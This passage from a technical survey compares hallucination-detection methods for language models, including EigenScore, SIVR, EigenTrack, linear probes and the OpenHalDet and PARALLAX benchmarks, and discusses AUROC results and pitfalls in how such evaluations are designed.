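| Which princes chose the Holy Roman Emperor? | "electors" every time | 1 | −2.63 | right |
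| Who has won the most Stanley Cups? | "the detroit red wings" every time | 1 | −2.63 | wrong |
| From whom did the United States win independence? | "england", "britain" or "great britain" | 3 | −2.23 | right |
| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night"? | five different people | 6 | −1.61 | wrong |
| When did they stop saying mass in Latin? | 1969 nine times, 1965 once | 6 | −1.59 | wrong |

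In each case, the number of eigenvalues above the minimum of 0.001 equals the number of distinct strings, because identical answers have identical embeddings. Each repeated answer leaves one eigenvalue at the minimum, which adds a logarithm of −3 to the average and lowers the score by about 0.3. EigenScore is therefore partly a count of distinct strings.

In the last two rows, one set of answers names five people, while the other gives almost the same date in several wordings, such as "1969", "in 1969" and "around 1969". Both sets contain six distinct strings, and their scores are almost equal. The embeddings do reduce the effect of wording. For example, the first set includes both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", and its smallest eigenvalue above the minimum is only 0.005. But Chen and colleagues' claim that embeddings solve the problem of different wordings with the same meaning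 looks too strong. EigenScore counts as correct on the Latin question because the reference answer is "from 1967 onwards", even though the model's answers nearly all agreed on the date.

### Results on generated answers

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on answers generated by LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. They counted an answer as correct if a separate sentence-embedding model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9. The CoQA dataset consists of conversations about a passage. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. Lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers share.

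| Score | Answers needed | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.627 | 0.583 | 0.746 | 0.836 |
| Lexical similarity | 10 | 0.736 | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.812 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.788 | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.820 |

EigenScore's results were strong in 2024 for a method that needs no training. It beat a simple comparison of words by 0.04 to 0.07 on three datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did better using only a single answer.

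The main comparison did not include a trained probe. In a further test on TruthfulQA, EigenScore classified between 76.7% and 81.3% of answers correctly, depending on the number of example prompts. A method that trains 1,024 probes on TruthfulQA reached 83.3%. Chen and colleagues took that figure from the probe method's original paper, where it was the best validation result, so the comparison is approximate.

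*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that is less favourable to EigenScore. It compares EigenScore with scores that need only one answer, including its own score, LSC. LSC averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, first within each word and then over each pair of neighbouring words, and takes the lowest pair average. Semantic entropy, another baseline, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are divided among the groups. The table gives AUROC for instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Every method scored the same main answers, and the paper labelled them with the same similarity threshold as *INSIDE*.

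| Score | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, SQuAD | Llama, CoQA | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, SQuAD | Qwen, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.785 | 0.737 | 0.709 | 0.804 | 0.572 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.797 | 0.755 | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Least probable token | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.836 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| LSC | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.673 | 0.730 |

EigenScore scored lower than LSC and semantic entropy in all six columns. The sampling settings may explain part of this, since Qiao and colleagues drew six samples at a temperature of 1.0, while Chen and colleagues drew ten at 0.5. In *INSIDE*, AUROC rose with the number of samples up to about 15 and dropped sharply at temperatures above 1.

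The labels for SQuAD and CoQA may also be unreliable. With Llama, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.39 and 0.32 on these datasets, far below guessing, so the answers labelled wrong tended to be the ones the model found more probable. This is possibly because a fluent, correct sentence can differ too much from a short reference to be labelled right. Longer answers also have more word pairs, any of which could have a low average, so LSC may benefit from such labels. On TriviaQA, where perplexity behaves normally, LSC beats EigenScore by only 0.041 and 0.018. Even so, LSC used only one answer and its token probabilities, while EigenScore used seven answers and the hidden states.

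### The cost of several answers

Chen and colleagues report that computing EigenScore from stored hidden states takes about 0.06 seconds per question, including the step that limits extreme activations, described below. Almost all the time goes to generating the extra answers. Qiao and colleagues needed 11.2 seconds to generate one answer to each of 100 prompts and 30.7 seconds to generate seven answers to each. Generating seven took only 2.7 times as long because a GPU can generate several answers in parallel. A server already running at full capacity would save less time this way. Some methods also use a second model to compare the meanings of the answers, which raised the total for the same test to 55.8 seconds.

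### Consistent errors and open questions

EigenScore is low whenever the answers agree, so it misses errors that the model repeats. In the Stanley Cup example, ten identical wrong answers scored −2.63, the same as ten identical right answers to another question. Perplexity did not distinguish them either, at 0.366 for the wrong answer and 0.361 for the right one.

More samples would not fix this, because EigenScore depends only on the inner products between embeddings. It reflects the angles and lengths of the hidden states relative to one another, but not where they lie. A trained probe uses a hidden state's position along a learned direction, so it can give the two sets of identical answers different scores. Whether the wrong set gets the higher score depends on the probe's training.

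Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by clipping extreme activations. In their examples, hidden states with many extreme values occurred alongside wrong answers that the model repeated. For each dimension in the second-to-last layer, they stored values from 3,000 recent tokens and capped new values at the cutoffs for the top and bottom 0.2%. EigenScore uses the middle layer, which comes before the clipped layer, so clipping can change the score only by changing which words the model samples. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests, so most of the consistent errors probably remain.

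The opposite failure occurs when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a river in Europe might answer "the Danube", "the Rhine" and "the Loire". All are correct, but their embeddings differ. In the two-answer example above, two right answers with a correlation of 0.2 would score −0.02. A model that answers "Sydney" twice when asked for Australia's capital would score −3.11, so EigenScore would rank the right answers as more likely to be wrong. This failure rarely shows up on question-answering benchmarks because their questions usually have one short reference answer. It would matter more for requests such as "suggest a book" or "explain why the war began".

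### Why paired examples cannot test EigenScore

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared EigenScore with single-layer probes on the same datasets. The three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and stored each weight in four bits, a form of compression called quantisation. Each dataset had at most 400 items in the paired-example setting. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models. The probe scores are for the oracle layer.

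| Dataset | Linear probe, one layer | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904 to 0.915 | 0.433 to 0.525 |
| HaluEval | 0.997 to 0.998 | 0.439 to 0.529 |
| FEVER | 0.921 to 0.960 | 0.497 to 0.527 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.489 to 0.528 |

The probe uses the supplied answer, while EigenScore samples ten new answers from the prompt alone. A right and a wrong answer to the same prompt should therefore get the same EigenScore, so the large gap between the two methods has almost nothing to do with EigenScore's quality.

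If each of n prompts has one right and one wrong answer, and both answers to prompt i have the same score sᵢ, the AUROC must be 0.5. The AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right answer and counts a tie as half. Answers to the same prompt tie, as do answers to different prompts with equal scores. If sᵢ is larger than sⱼ, the wrong answer to i scores higher than the right answer to j, but the wrong answer to j scores lower than the right answer to i. These two comparisons cancel, so the average over all n² comparisons is one half.

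The measured values are not exactly 0.5, probably because the study drew new samples for each item or because some pairs were missing an item. The study also computed EigenScore from the final layer, which did much worse than the middle layer in *INSIDE*, but no layer could have made EigenScore work here. The author acknowledges that the two kinds of detector measure different things in this setting.

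The same limit applies to a probe that reads only the last prompt token. A fair comparison of EigenScore with a probe would test both on the same labeled answers from one model.

### A score without training still depends on choices

EigenScore has no weights to fit to labels, so it cannot overfit them the way a probe can. But someone still has to choose the layer, token, α, number of samples and temperature, and choosing these by their AUROC on the test answers would use the test labels. With only a few settings to choose, the resulting inflation in AUROC should be small compared with what fitting a probe's thousands of weights to the same labels could cause.

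A training-free score also assumes in advance whether high or low values indicate an error, and that assumption can be wrong. Chain-of-Embedding, for example, tracks how far and how sharply the hidden state moves from one layer to the next. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of this method had an AUROC of 0.654 on science questions with Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 with Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the score's sign would have raised the second AUROC to 0.677, but nobody could have known to reverse it without labels.

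Using the score to accept or reject an answer also requires a cut-off. In their examples, Chen and colleagues used −1.74, which they chose with the help of labelled answers.

### Spread across the layers of one answer

Srey and colleagues train a classifier to learn how spread relates to errors. Their method, SIVR, needs only one answer. At each token, it treats the hidden states from the embedding to the last layer as a set of points and describes them with two numbers. It adds a third from the model's output:

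- *Generalised variance* is the logarithm of the determinant of the points' regularised covariance matrix. The calculation is much like EigenScore's, with layers in place of answers.
- *Circular variance* scales every hidden state to length 1, averages them, and subtracts the length of the average from 1. It is 0 if all layers point the same way and 0.29 for two layers at right angles.
- *Token entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

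Generalised variance and circular variance are complementary measures of spread. Generalised variance depends on both length and direction, but it can be very low when the points hardly vary in a few directions, even if they vary a lot in others. Circular variance depends only on the average angle between layers, so length does not affect it.

SIVR adds ten principal components of the hidden states to these three numbers. A small transformer then reads the tokens in order and gives the probability of an error. The order could matter because an error may appear as a sudden change. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the generalised variance settles down and then jumps at "Portugal". (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde.)

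The tests cover twelve datasets. In seven, the model answers questions on subjects including trivia, medicine and mathematics, and in five it judges whether a statement is true. Most of the datasets have about 1,000 examples, of which Srey and colleagues used 80% for training. The table gives AUROC averaged over all twelve datasets for two instruction-tuned models. TAD is a trained detector that uses attention weights and token probabilities.

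| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's last-token network | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| TAD | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| SIVR | 0.795 | 0.809 |

SIVR beat the last-token network by 0.048 and 0.041. It beat TAD by an average of 0.031 when a third model, Ministral-8B, was included. Each test set has only about 200 answers, so the results on individual datasets are noisy. SIVR's lead of 0.012 over TAD on the smaller Llama could be due to chance.

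The single-token baseline is probably weak, since Srey and colleagues describe it as using the last layer and trained it on only about 800 answers per dataset. The table is more informative about sampling-based methods. On the same models' answers to the same datasets, the single-token baseline still did better than semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.08. Srey and colleagues did not test EigenScore, but it relies on the same kind of disagreement between sampled answers as semantic entropy.

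SIVR is also much faster than sampling. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, it took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.25 for the last-token network and 5.20 for semantic entropy, which uses sampling. Computing the determinant adds little time because it can be done with a matrix that has one row per layer instead of one row per dimension.

### Which features do the work?

Srey and colleagues retrained the sequence classifier with different inputs. The table gives average AUROC over the twelve datasets.

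| Input at each token | Ministral-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of spread | 0.713 | 0.771 | 0.740 |
| Two measures of spread and token entropy | 0.763 | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| Ten principal components | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Full hidden states | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| SIVR | 0.781 | 0.795 | 0.809 |

Three numbers per token (two measures of spread across layers, plus token entropy) do nearly as well as full hidden states with thousands of dimensions, averaging 0.764 compared with 0.774. Token entropy comes from the output probabilities rather than from spread across layers, and adding it raised the score on Ministral by 0.05. There is no result for a classifier that reads only the sequence of token entropies, so it is hard to say how much the two measures of spread would add to it.

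A classifier given the full hidden states for every token also scored higher than the last-token network on both Llama models, by 0.034 and 0.021. These gains are similar to those from pooling tokens in earlier sections, which suggests that at least about half of SIVR's lead over the last-token network comes from using all the tokens. Replacing the transformer classifier with a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time, lowered the full method's score on Ministral from 0.781 to 0.738.

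Srey and colleagues also found that SIVR works best on long answers. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.847 on short answers and 0.994 on long ones. They suggest that longer texts show clearer patterns. The labels may also contribute to this gap. The prompt asked for only the final answer, and an answer counted as right only if its wording overlapped closely with a short reference, so a long answer could easily be marked wrong even if it contained the correct answer.

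SIVR misses some errors where one name is wrong in an otherwise fluent answer, and it wrongly flags some correct answers that contain rare names or technical terms. HalluTracer mostly beat a baseline adapted from SIVR on TruthfulQA.

### Does spread transfer to new datasets?

For the out-of-distribution test, Srey and colleagues trained on one of the seven question datasets and tested on another, using Ministral-8B. The table averages over the datasets.

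| Input | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (ten components) | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| Three numbers | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| SIVR | 0.733 | 0.587 |

The hidden states were useless on a new dataset. The three numbers remained somewhat useful there, and adding hidden states to them improved results on the original dataset but worsened them on the new one. Srey and colleagues attribute the hidden states' poor transfer to overfitting, which their many dimensions make easier. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the hidden states' same-dataset score matches that of the version with only ten components. The directions that separate right from wrong answers in one dataset may represent something else in another.

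An AUROC of 0.606 is still low. In the main results for Ministral, the average entropy of the answer's tokens reached 0.644 on the same seven datasets and semantic entropy reached 0.663, both without training. These figures may not come from exactly the same test answers, but they suggest that a simple untrained score would have worked better than the trained classifier on an unfamiliar dataset.

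### EigenTrack

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) measures spread across tokens and layers together. At each step, it joins the hidden states of several layers into one vector and collects the vectors of the most recent tokens in a matrix. It then computes the eigenvalues of their covariance and summarises them in 22 features, such as the largest eigenvalues, the ratio of the first to the second, and their distance from the pattern that pure noise would produce. A recurrent network processes these features as the model generates its answer and can raise a warning before the answer is finished.

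With the best of three recurrent networks, AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.941 across seven models. But these scores may be a poor measure of how well the networks detect factual errors. Ettori and colleagues produced the "hallucinated" answers by giving the model a passage with an unrelated question, and the factual answers by giving it the passage's own question. A detector can score well by detecting that the question does not fit the passage, which it could do before the model starts to answer.

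## How can a real gain be told from overfitting?

The gains from combining layers or tokens are mostly small. LayerMix beat the oracle layer by 0.002 AUROC, and CLAP and ACT-ViT beat their single-layer baselines by roughly 0.01 to 0.03. A better-tuned penalty, a lucky split or a test set that shares questions with the training set can produce differences of the same size.

### A fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether averaging five layers beats a probe on one layer. A fair comparison has six steps:

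1. Give both methods the same answers, labels and hidden states, and tune them equally. If the five-layer method tries ten regularisation strengths, the one-layer probe tries the same ten.
2. Split the data by question, so that all answers to one question stay on the same side.
3. Choose the layer, the token, C and any weights inside the training data.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, which change the split and the training run.
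5. Measure the difference in AUROC on the same test answers, with a confidence interval for the difference itself.
6. Apply both finished detectors, unchanged, to a dataset that played no part in the earlier steps.

Even careful studies tend to omit a safeguard. Lee and colleagues, for example, do not mention keeping all answers to a question in the same data split. They used 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about five per question. Right answers to the same question often mean nearly the same thing, so a probe could learn one in training and recognise another in the test. This would raise every method's score, but perhaps not equally. Di Cicco avoided the problem by using only one program per task.

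Choosing settings on the test set also inflates results, and Rathmayr and colleagues measured by how much. They chose the best of 84 combinations of reading model and mixing weight on a random half of their test responses, scored it on the other half, and repeated this for 400 random halves. On average, the winner's AUROC was 0.002 too high, a small bias but as large as LayerMix's whole margin over the oracle layer.

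Lee and colleagues reran their experiments with stricter nested cross-validation. The estimates moved by up to 0.010, which they call negligible. That shift is negligible next to LayerMix's lead of 0.036 over the last layer, but a margin of 0.002 could disappear unless the shift affects both methods almost equally.

### Matched regularisation

Lee and colleagues showed how much the penalty matters by comparing C = 1.0, a common default, with C = 0.001. The table gives their full results for instruction-tuned models, which also include LayerMix. Each value is the AUROC averaged over three models.

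| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, C = 1.0 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| Last layer, C = 0.001 | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Oracle layer, C = 1.0 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| Oracle layer, C = 0.001 | 0.951 | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| LayerMix, C = 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.960 |

(The LayerMix mean is the published figure; the three datasets imply 0.959.)

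The stronger penalty alone raised the one-layer probe's score by 0.022, more than most methods gain from aggregation. LayerMix would appear to gain 0.025 over the poorly regularised probe, but it gains at most 0.003 over the matched one. The base models in the earlier comparison showed the same pattern.

The penalty's effect on the oracle layer was largest on HaluEval-Dialogue, at 0.030, even though each probe there had about 16,000 training examples and at most 4,096 dimensions. Tuning can therefore matter even when there are several times more examples than dimensions. The exact size of the effect is less certain because, for the base models, Lee and colleagues report 0.928 for a probe with no penalty in their main text but 0.950 in an appendix.

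Rathmayr and colleagues found an even larger effect with different data. With the default penalty, their probes on the full averaged hidden state scored between 0.786 and 0.851, and reducing the vector to 512 principal components raised the scores by 0.028 to 0.102. When they instead matched the regularisation by choosing C on the training data, the uncompressed probes reached 0.886 to 0.900 and beat the compressed ones by 0.006 to 0.010.

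The range of penalty strengths tested also matters. Di Cicco's procedure most often selected C = 0.001, the strongest penalty he allowed, so an even stronger one might have done better. A search that goes no lower than C = 0.1 could miss most of the benefit.

### When can a test detect a gain of 0.002?

Let s be the standard error of each detector's AUROC, and let ρ be the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples of test answers. The standard error of their difference is

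s√(2(1 − ρ))

Testing the detectors on separate answers makes ρ zero. Testing them on the same answers usually makes ρ high, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

Suppose the detectors have true AUROCs of 0.950 and 0.952, and that ρ is 0.95 when they share a test set. The intervals below are for a measured gain of exactly 0.002.

| Test set | s | 95% interval, separate answers | 95% interval, same answers |
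|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right, 100 wrong | 0.016 | −0.042 to 0.046 | −0.008 to 0.012 |
| 10,000 right, 10,000 wrong | 0.0016 | −0.002 to 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.003 |

Results on the small test set can't settle this question, because they are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.008 to a gain five times the measured one. The large set is big enough to detect the gain, but only if both detectors score the same answers. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 5,000 answers of each kind. Only HaluEval-Dialogue is that large among the datasets Lee and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues still found six of nine differences between LayerMix and the oracle layer significant, which is possible if ρ exceeds 0.95, as expected for probes on neighbouring layers.

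A paired bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two detectors' scores without any formula. It draws a random sample of test answers with replacement, scores both detectors on that sample and records the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If questions have several answers each, the procedure should draw questions instead of individual answers and include all the answers to each question drawn.

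Rathmayr and colleagues' results show how much pairing can narrow an interval. The interval for their best combined detector's AUROC ran from 0.913 to 0.935, a width of 0.022. Changing the detector's mixing weight from 0.50 to 0.45 raised AUROC by 0.0004, and the paired interval for that change was only 0.001 wide.

The bootstrap keeps the trained detectors fixed, so it misses the variation that a new training sample would cause. Repeating the procedure with several seeds captures some of that variation, but random splits of one dataset reuse the same examples, so they are not independent experiments. Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 comes from 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. For a sample of that size, the usual approximation gives an uncertainty of about ±0.03 in performance on new tasks.

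### Random labels and answer length

A random-label test shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. AUROC on held-out answers should fall to about 0.5. A higher value indicates a leak, such as choosing the layer on the test answers. Lee and colleagues obtained 0.500 ± 0.003.

When shuffled labels are used to check for a leak, the shuffle has to come before training. In *PARALLAX*, a benchmark of 22 detection methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) shuffled only the test labels and averaged the AUROC over 30 shuffles. Any fixed set of scores averages an AUROC of 0.5 under that procedure, so the check cannot reveal a leak.

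Shuffling labels answer by answer also misses leaks between answers to the same question, since those answers then have unrelated labels. A better test for these leaks gives each question one random label, shared by all its answers. If the split puts answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, a probe that recognises the question will score above 0.5.

A test with random labels cannot detect a shortcut that correlates with the true labels, such as answer length. A detector that uses only length can check for this one. In Lee and colleagues' data, such a detector had an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial, and removing the effect of length changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. Length was more predictive in Rathmayr and colleagues' data, with an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses of similar length, their best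 probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

Text length is most important to check when a method reads many tokens, because maximum pooling and zero-padding can both reveal it. A pooling method could therefore beat a one-token probe partly because it picks up length better. Recomputing the gain within groups of texts of similar length would show whether this is happening.

When a test set mixes sources with different error rates, a detector can also score well by recognising the source. In the RAGTruth test set that Rathmayr and colleagues used, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contained unsupported claims, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on all responses together, but averaged 0.857 when they calculated AUROC separately for each model.

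### Error directions differ between datasets

A gain that passes these checks may still hold only for the dataset that produced it. In each of their three datasets, Lee and colleagues measured the direction from the average hidden state for right answers to the average for wrong ones. The directions from different datasets were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal). Random directions in 4,000 dimensions would average about 0.013.

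The directions found on two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine similarity of 0.849. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves share a format and a writing style, so directions that reflected only those features would match just as well.

A modest number of new labels did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B probes from one dataset to another using 500 labelled examples from the new one. The adapted probes averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the new dataset. More than half of the performance above guessing was still missing, though Lee and colleagues describe the result as rapid recovery. Comparing the adapted probes with a probe trained on the 500 new examples alone would have shown whether the old dataset contributed anything.

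The pilot on generated answers is the most worrying case because the model and the benchmark stayed the same. The direction learned from supplied answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the direction for the model's own answers. With 817 answers, its AUROC of 0.477 was about one standard error below 0.5, so the direction was probably uninformative rather than reversed.

Probes sometimes transfer better than this. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without retraining them. The four probes, each using a single layer, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth also includes summaries, so training on a task does not guarantee good transfer to the same task in another dataset.

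### Why more layers or tokens need not repair the shift

On a new dataset, a linear probe with weights w gives right and wrong answers average scores that differ by w·d, where d is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. If w and d are orthogonal, this gap is zero. In the averaging formula derived earlier, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to each layer's gap D, so when D = 0 the ratio stays at zero however many layers are averaged, even though averaging reduces noise. The same holds for averaging over tokens.

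Using more layers can help if a few of them have directions that transfer. Suppose two of eight layers keep a gap of 1.4 on the new dataset, the other six have none, and the layers' scores have a correlation of 0.75. The mean of all eight has an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.84 for either good layer alone. Averaging is safer than picking one of the eight at random, but the two good layers cannot be identified from the training labels if all eight work equally well on the training dataset.

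A joint probe has the same problem, with more weights to fit. If a dataset-specific pattern separates the training answers better than a general one, training will favour the specific pattern. Earlier results are consistent with this: CLAP beat a validated single layer by only 1.4% on new question sets, learned token weights transferred worse than CLAP in one test, and adding hidden states to SIVR's three numbers reduced performance on new datasets.

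Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a multi-layer probe that failed to transfer between datasets. They trained a logistic probe on the differences between four layers of Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on six datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.504 over the 30 pairs of different training and test datasets, although one pair reached 0.725. The exact figures are doubtful because the table with these results lists an AUROC of 0.804 when the probe was trained and tested on HaluBench, while the paper's main results list 0.915.

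### The ranking can change with the number of labels

Lee and colleagues' probe on three partial-least-squares directions did better than the full probe with 200 or fewer labels but worse with 500 or more. The first of the three directions is the difference between the class averages, which can be estimated roughly from a small sample. The full probe must also learn weights for thousands of other dimensions, and 200 examples are too few to distinguish the useful dimensions from those that look useful by chance.

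Those other dimensions help on the full datasets, where a probe with two directions scored 0.910, one with five scored 0.941, and the full probe scored 0.952. Which method scores higher can therefore depend on the training size. In HalluTracer's training-size experiment, Fisher weights similarly fell behind the plain mean when data were scarce. A team with 150 labelled answers should compare detectors trained on about 150.

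### OpenHalDet

Shared benchmarks make some of these comparisons easier by giving every detector the same data. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. Four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. All detectors used the same answers, the same five extra samples and the same split of each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data.

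Besides EigenScore, three detectors are most relevant here. Azaria and Mitchell's network uses the last layer's activations, apparently averaged over the answer's tokens. MIND joins such an average to the last token's hidden state. ICR Probe summarises how attention and hidden states change from layer to layer. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models, with perplexity for comparison.

| Task | Azaria and Mitchell | MIND | ICR Probe | EigenScore | Perplexity |
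|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (8 datasets) | 0.780 | 0.774 | 0.599 | 0.614 | 0.703 |
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.728 | 0.572 | 0.551 | 0.689 |
| Summaries | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.724 | 0.714 |
| Code | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.596 | 0.665 | 0.609 |
| Tool use | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.608 | 0.641 | 0.769 |
| All 17 datasets | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.682 |

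Overall, the two single-layer detectors clearly beat EigenScore and the cross-layer detector, ICR Probe. But ICR Probe does not use the hidden states directly, so its weak result is poor evidence against averaging or concatenating layers, neither of which the benchmark includes. EigenScore may be at a disadvantage because the benchmark computes it from the last layer with five samples at a temperature of 1.0, while Chen and colleagues used the middle layer and ten samples at 0.5.

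MIND performs about as well as Azaria and Mitchell's network, but one very small test set has a surprisingly large effect on the comparison. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, MIND had an AUROC of 0.578 and the other network 0.953. Every AUROC for that model and dataset is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the test set has only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and so at most 65 answers. Excluding it changes MIND's 0.015 deficit on Qwen3-8B to a 0.008 lead. On seven datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, MIND led by 0.796 to 0.757. Adding the last token may help a little, although the two networks also differ in size and training.

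Test size varies greatly elsewhere too. With Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC interval for Azaria and Mitchell's network was 0.809 to 0.845 on 1,964 TriviaQA answers, but 0.56 to 0.94 on 33 answers to the programming set HumanEval. The benchmark also reverses any score whose AUROC on the test answers would fall below 0.5, so a useless detector would average about 0.59 on 33 answers. This may explain part of EigenScore's good result on code.

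Li and colleagues used one random seed. Their benchmark covers many tasks, but they trained the supervised detectors separately for each dataset, so it does not test whether a detector trained on one task works on another.

A separate efficiency test, which used at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, suggests how the ranking might change with fewer labels. Azaria and Mitchell's network averaged 0.583 and EigenScore 0.731, whereas on the full datasets the network led by 0.725 to 0.656. The small test is very noisy, with only about 20 test answers per dataset, but a trained network would probably struggle with about 60 training examples.

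### PARALLAX and concatenated layers

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested concatenation on twelve models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. They compared a logistic probe on one layer's last-token activations with a probe on the concatenated activations of three layers, with each layer averaged over the response tokens.

| Dataset | One layer, last token | Three layers, all tokens | Models on which three layers won |
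|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.718 | 8 of 12 |
| HaluBench | 0.879 | 0.883 | 7 of 12 |

Most of the TruthfulQA gain comes from Qwen3-32B, where AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.817. Without that model, the average gain is 0.003. The researchers had to extract Qwen3-32B's hidden states again after a numerical overflow, which may have affected the comparison. The two probes also use activations from different tokens, so even the remaining gain may not come from the extra layers.

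The same paper shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent gain. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe on differences between four layers scored higher than its own best single-layer version, by 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench. Compared with the ordinary last-token probe in the paper's main results, it scored 0.022 lower on TruthfulQA and 0.004 higher on HaluBench.

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Its multi-layer probe beat the best single layer on every model tested, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. This is the strongest result here for combining layers, if the single-layer probes were trained with the same objective and tuned as carefully. Tuning matters because changes in regularisation alone have produced gains of that size.

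EigenScore scored 0.50 on both HaluBench and RAGTruth in *PARALLAX*. The RAGTruth test, at least, was unfair because GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama-2 models wrote the labelled responses, while Llama-3.3-70B generated the sampled answers. Disagreement among one model's answers is weak evidence about whether another model's response contains an error.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that every method is close to guessing on RAGTruth, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. But their table includes a score of 0.78, and Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference, since *PARALLAX* used 500 RAGTruth responses in total and Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090.

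The paper's warning about supplied answers has better support. The probe on layer differences scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Supplied answers can also be too easy to classify to reveal a gain. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, single-layer probes reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, so combining layers or tokens could not have added more than 0.003.
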